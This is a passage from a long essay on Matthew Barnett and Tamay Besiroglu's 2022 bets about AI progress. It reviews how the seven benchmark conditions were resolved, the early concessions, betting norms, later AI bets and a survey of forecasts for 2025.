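The robot condition is the only one Barnett still thought they had been "fundamentally right" about. A video or report had to show a robot loading and unloading an ordinary dishwasher in less than 120% of the time a person takes. The video or report also had to give the malfunction rate and let viewers time at least ten dishes. Errors, meaning anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish, had to occur in fewer than 1% of full loading-and-unloading tests. The robot was not allowed to follow movements programmed in advance for a known arrangement.

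These rules exclude most demonstrations. When a reader mentioned a 2016 video from the robotics company Boston Dynamics, Barnett replied that it showed a robot putting one cup in a dishwasher and one can in the bin, apparently by following a program. Even with a much better robot, a company would have to run about 300 full tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. One reader doubted that anyone would film that many tests, and another thought AI experts might be able to build the robot but never bother. In a dispute, the bettors would email the first author of the paper or video and ask whether the robot qualified, although that person would have an interest in saying yes.

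Tesla's condition has a similar problem, because it depends on Tesla itself publishing error rates for its full self-driving mode over a reasonable mix of weather and roads. A mistake counts as major if, without a person stepping in, the car would have hit something, grossly broken a traffic law, endangered life or failed to reach its destination. A list of crashes wouldn't be enough, because Tesla would also have to count the mistakes that drivers prevented, which means judging what each car would have done if the driver had left it alone.

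Barnett had wanted the condition to require something like human-level driving, but he came to think that 100,000 miles wasn't very far to go without a major mistake, because most people drive much farther than that in their lives. At the start, a reader had asked why the condition covered only Tesla, when the advance might come from Waymo, Aurora or another company. The reader suggested accepting any self-driving service, but the published terms still covered only Tesla, so Waymo's cars can't meet the condition however well they drive.

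### The verdict under the written terms

| Condition | Status on 1 January 2026 | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Almost certainly not met | Wrong answers limit an honest virology score to about 67% |
| Training run | Open | Needs a credible estimate for a single run |
| MATH | Met in September 2024 | o1 scored 94.8%; a strict contamination rule might exclude it |
| APPS | Open | Needs a published APPS score |
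| Olympiad gold | Met in July 2025 | Two systems scored 35 points out of 42 |
| Dishwashing robot | Open | Needs timed tests with an error rate |
| Tesla | Open | Needs error statistics from Tesla |

The takers needed two conditions to be met, and the MATH and Olympiad results met two. The four conditions still open could only add to that total. The same two results also decide the 2030 bet, and nothing that has happened in 2026 can reverse them.

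The answer depends on the MATH condition. Someone who rejects o1's score because a few test questions might have leaked would have to reject nearly every other high score on MATH for the same reason. Without o1's score, the Olympiad is the only clear success, and the takers would also have needed one of the four open conditions. A more generous reader who accepted a high average on MMLU or ignored its faulty questions could count three. Two is the fairest count because it keeps the offerers' explicit requirement for every MMLU subject without making the MATH condition impossible to meet.

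Nobody had the job of choosing between these readings. Helm-Burger asked for an arbiter when he took the bet, but the published terms did not name one. They included a procedure for disputes about the training run and the robot, but not about the benchmarks.

Some of these problems could have been avoided in April 2022. One reader asked for the best current score on each task, how it had changed over time and how well people did. Answering would have exposed the weak 6.9% baseline on MATH and the trend in training runs. The forecast would still have been hard. A commenter who worked with robots predicted that AI would not meet the MMLU, MATH, APPS or Olympiad conditions even by 2030, while another expected it to meet all seven by 2024.

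The Olympiad was the best of the seven conditions. The organisers write new problems every year, which mostly prevents contamination, and people already agree on how to mark the answers. Any company could enter, and several badly wanted to announce a gold medal. The Tesla condition had none of these advantages. Barnett and Besiroglu could have improved it by accepting any company's cars and an independent count of their mistakes. A rule that removed questions with proven errors would have been enough to make the MMLU condition possible.

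## Conceding early, and what bets on AI forecasts can show

Under the written terms, the takers won in July 2025. Barnett had conceded more than two years earlier, when AI had not clearly met any of the seven conditions.

Barnett set out his change of view on 5 December 2022 in *Updating my AI timelines*. The post defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% in a year, or an event of comparable significance. His median date for it was now 2047, though he thought the most likely year was around 2035. The median was much later because he allowed for deliberate slowdowns, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". Assuming none of these applied, he would have bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039.

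One of his reasons was that ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason over long sequences better than he had thought, although he blamed his earlier view on his own ignorance, since he had never been good at prompting GPT-3. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, perhaps to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and how much AI might speed up its own development. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, instead of the twenty he had once imagined. Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines too, and he gave that some weight even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. His reasons did not include the seven conditions.

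### Two concessions

In March 2023, after reviewing the conditions, Barnett told a reader that he was considering paying at once. He did not "look forward to years of people declaring victory early", which he thought had already begun. He conceded on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but did not ask Besiroglu to do the same. He wrote that he had not lost yet but very probably would, and that any win would likely be on a technicality, which "wouldn't be very interesting".

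Helm-Burger accepted, but reserved the right to reverse the decision and the payment if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", presumably meaning that AI progress had slowed. He promised to spend the money on equipment for his AI safety research. Besiroglu conceded nine months after Barnett, on 23 December 2023. Helm-Burger later confirmed that both men had paid him.

Conceding early costs the loser an expected amount equal to the whole pot times their remaining chance of winning. If Barnett and Besiroglu still had a 10% chance of winning each bet in March 2023, they gave up an expected $100 on the 2026 bet and $200 on the 2030 one. That is a small price for ending an argument, and Helm-Burger got his money almost seven years before his deadline.

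Barnett was also right to worry about technicalities. *Mantic Monday* describes a prediction market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which was to be settled by a research institute's map. A few hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured, so the market paid out "yes" bets, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. A market with thousands of traders has to follow its rules even when the result is absurd, but two people who trust each other can agree to ignore such a result. Barnett could have won because of errors in MMLU's answer key or because nobody had published an APPS score, and neither would have been much evidence about AI.

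The best argument for waiting to settle a bet comes from one that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made in June 2022 about image generators. After three months, he announced that he had won the three-year bet. Commenters objected, and a team of professional data labellers decided that the pictures still weren't right. Alexander agreed to wait, and the official judge ruled in his favour in June 2025. He had correctly predicted how the technology would improve, but he declared victory too early. Barnett had less reason to deceive himself, because conceding meant paying the other side.

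Even so, his concession made the bet look more one-sided than it was. AI took about 39 months to meet two conditions, and did so less than six months before the earlier deadline, but one reader remarked that "to lose in 1 year is something". In March 2023, another reader called the MMLU and training-run conditions "almost certain". Barnett said this was overconfident even though he was conceding, and he was clearly right about MMLU.

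A bettor can pay early and still find out what happens. Manifold's market on whether AI would meet two of the conditions by 2026 stayed open after both men conceded. In February 2025, traders still gave the offerers an 8% chance of winning. On the 2030 version, Manifold traders had given them only 1.9% in September 2024.

### Did losing mean that AGI was close?

One reader thought Barnett should now accept Not Relevant's claim. The reader argued that the bet was meant to test whether dangerous AI was three to seven years away, and that since Barnett had lost it, he should expect such AI between 2025 and 2029 rather than in 2047.

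Barnett disagreed because people mean different things by AGI. Over the previous two years, his median forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for the college-exam version and from about 2070 to 2047 for radical change in human life. He could imagine very impressive software taking a long time to change ordinary life, for example because of regulation or war.

The reader also wrongly treated a test's failure to refute a claim as proof of it. Suppose someone in 2022 gave short timelines a 5% chance and was certain that, if those timelines were right, AI would meet two conditions by 2026. Suppose they also thought AI had a 50% chance of meeting both conditions even if AGI was far off. When AI meets them, the 5% should rise to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or 9.5%. Someone who started at 30% should move to 46%. If the conditions were so easy that AI had a 90% chance of meeting them anyway, the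 5% should rise only to 5.5%.

The loss should have moved people towards short timelines, but how far depends on how hard they thought it would be to meet the bet's conditions without AGI. Barnett had expected from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, and he later wrote that his credence in winning was never very high, only high enough to make the bet seem worthwhile. He could therefore lose without changing his beliefs about AGI much.

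A commenter on the original offer had made a better case for a large change of view. Barnett had said that AI would pass all of these benchmarks well before it reached AGI. The commenter replied that passing even one without gaming the test would be significant evidence that AGI was not many years off, because it would come only 14 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The commenter also asked what a machine would still lack for doing AI research if it could invent a method for solving a new mathematics problem.

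AI won Olympiad gold in 2025 without transforming the economy that year, so Barnett was right that there would be a gap between the two. How long it will last is less clear. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months. But he also described AI managers struggling to run a real café and shop, and he listed the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The revenue growth is evidence against the view that useful products would lag far behind test scores, but it is still far from 30% growth in world output.

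Barnett and Besiroglu now work on closing that gap. In April 2025 they left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize with their colleague Ege Erdil. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI and aims to automate all work. A month earlier, Barnett and Erdil had argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating a wide range of ordinary jobs, and much less from automating research. This view fits the slow takeoff Barnett described in 2022. People can work on full automation and still think it is far off. Erdil, for example, has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

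### Accept the bet or change your mind

Many LessWrong users treat betting as a duty. According to LessWrong's page on betting, anyone offered a bet they expect to profit from should generally either accept it or revise their beliefs until they no longer expect to profit. The page allows some exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other person will pay.

The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit. He suggested that the New York Times bet part of the election forecaster Nate Silver's salary at the odds given by Silver's own model. The newspaper would choose the side at random and tell Silver only after the election, which would give him a reason to get the odds right without making him hope for either result.

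Bets also force people to be precise. One would-be taker had asked for a clause about deliberate slowdowns by the major laboratories. When OpenAI revealed that it had tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it, another reader asked whether that counted, and the person who had proposed the clause didn't know. In an ordinary argument about slowdowns, people might not have noticed how vague the idea was.

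Barnett's mistakes are probably the best evidence for the norm. His bet on MATH gave him a reason to download the questions when the scores jumped, and since he had published his conditions, he had to explain in public what was wrong with them. He feared that losing would destroy his credibility. A reader reassured him that making the bet was virtuous and pointed out that few people had been interested in taking it.

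It is harder to say how much money a bet needs. One commenter called $1,000 "basically nothing these days". Another knew people for whom it would once have been nearly lifesaving, and a third said that even someone who would never miss the money would not throw it away on a bet they didn't take seriously. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Its writer needed to be 91% sure of this to break even, so the offer expressed strong confidence despite the small sum. A person's largest stake may also lie outside the bet. The writer apologised for not betting more, but had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and described the lost income as "a bet against the universe".

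The norm is least useful for judging people who decline a bet. Barnett later thought his terms were so poor that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have noticed, and a reader pointed out that dozens if not hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines had read the offer. The norm implies that those members should have rushed to accept if they believed what they said.

But accepting offered little expected gain. A reader who gave the takers an 80% chance in the 2030 bet would expect to make 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,500, or $100, over almost eight years. To be confident of that 80%, the reader would have had to study seven sets of rules and several benchmarks, then trust two people on the internet to pay. Barnett admitted that the weaknesses were hard to see without digging into the details, which he hadn't done. For most people, declining was the sensible choice and didn't require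 changing their beliefs. Anyone who expected money to lose much of its value after AGI had even less reason to accept.

Some people don't want to bet at all. The commenter who worked with robots sided with the offerers on nearly every condition, but when another reader proposed a bet at the same 3:1 odds, replied, "I'm not interested in betting money." That refusal is weak evidence that the commenter secretly expected fast progress, and the shortage of takers is equally weak evidence about what people with short timelines believe.

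Another critic pointed out that nobody gets credit for a bet until someone wins it. If short timelines were right, people who waited for the result might learn this "dangerously late". Barnett's early concession partly addressed this objection, but a bettor who cared more about the money could have waited until 2025 to concede.

### Other bets on AI

By the time he conceded, Barnett had also bet on fast AI progress. In January 2023, ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan was unimpressed and thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what is promised. Barnett was surprised that anyone could find a D disappointing, when ten years earlier a program could rarely answer such questions coherently.

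*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett, who staked $500 each. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it earns at least an A- on five of them. He paid his $500 in advance. He can appeal to Tabarrok against an unfair exam or grade, and Tabarrok can replace the exam with an older one. The bet is off if they have to exclude more than four exams. These terms are much better than those of the 2022 offer because they name an arbiter, provide for faulty questions and use exams that Caplan has to write anyway.

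Two months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking and gave it 66, with 60 enough for an A. Caplan (2023) reported a score of 73 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, though knowledgeable friends assured him it hadn't. He then tried a new midterm from autumn 2023 and, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, gave the model 74 out of 90, with 50 enough for an A. By February 2025, Manifold's traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the bet. Caplan will almost certainly lose, though the deadline is still more than two years away.

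Besiroglu later bet on deep learning against Mike Knoop, a founder of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Knoop favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples it has seen. In February 2025, Manifold's traders gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning.

A bet on an AI market crash by the end of 2026 had the opposite problem to Barnett's, because its conditions were too hard to meet. Marcus Abramovitch put up $25,000 against $5,000 from Remmelt, an AI critic who planned to use any winnings to organise resistance to weakened AI companies. As Remmelt and Marcus defined it, a crash required at least two of these three things:

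- OpenAI earns less than $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026.
- Anthropic earns less than $400 million in 2025 or 2026.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt needed a 16.7% chance of winning to break even. He put his chance at about 25%, so he expected to make $2,500 on average. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at 4%, so he expected to make $3,800 himself. But the bet's conditions didn't match Remmelt's forecast very well. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most likely in investment, and thought subscription revenue might mostly hold up. He later cut his estimate to 12.5%, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but said he would keep his commitment.

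In early 2026 a commenter worked out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the revenue thresholds for both years. OpenAI alone had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. Since only the Nvidia condition was left, Remmelt could no longer win. Abramovitch agreed and asked for payment. This is a much safer reason to settle early than Barnett's, because it depends on arithmetic rather than a forecast.

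People disagreed about the size of the stakes here too. Abramovitch, who had offered to bet more, thought that small bets allow "cheap signaling". A reader replied that the size of a bet should be judged against the bettor's income, and Remmelt said his income wasn't high.

A larger bet from August 2026 measures economic change directly. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession won't count. MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even on average. The $300,000 at stake is a hundred times what was at stake in the two 2022 bets. The condition is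 also much closer to what Barnett meant by transformative AI, though it would be less suitable for someone who expects a fast takeoff.

### Forecasts without money

A bet usually produces one result for two people. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
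|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

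The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. A single bet could not have shown which of these questions they forecast well.

Part of the revenue error may have come from an outdated starting point. The survey gave annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Judging by the reasons they gave, many forecasters also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion; revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

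In the survey, people who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected this later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with either view of AGI can be good at predicting test scores, so Barnett's losing a bet on test scores is weak evidence about which view is right.

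Written forecasts can also show where two people disagree. In the discussion under *Updating my AI timelines*, Kokotajlo asked a reader with much longer timelines to criticise his year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. They disagreed about whether AI would be able to order a USB stick online by 2024, and about how far it would understand what it was doing. The reader roughly accepted many of the predictions but still didn't think AGI would be close in 2026. Kokotajlo said that if 2026 looked much as he had described, he would say that AGI was very near. If they had bet only on the predictions they shared, they would have missed this disagreement. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided a similar problem in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* by stating in advance how much the result should change an observer's trust in each of them.

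People who have no money at stake may put less effort into their answers. Some forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average implied by the survey's background information. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit, and that many people chose round numbers for the question on public concern. But betting money doesn't guarantee care, since Barnett didn't read the MATH questions until two months after he had bet on them.
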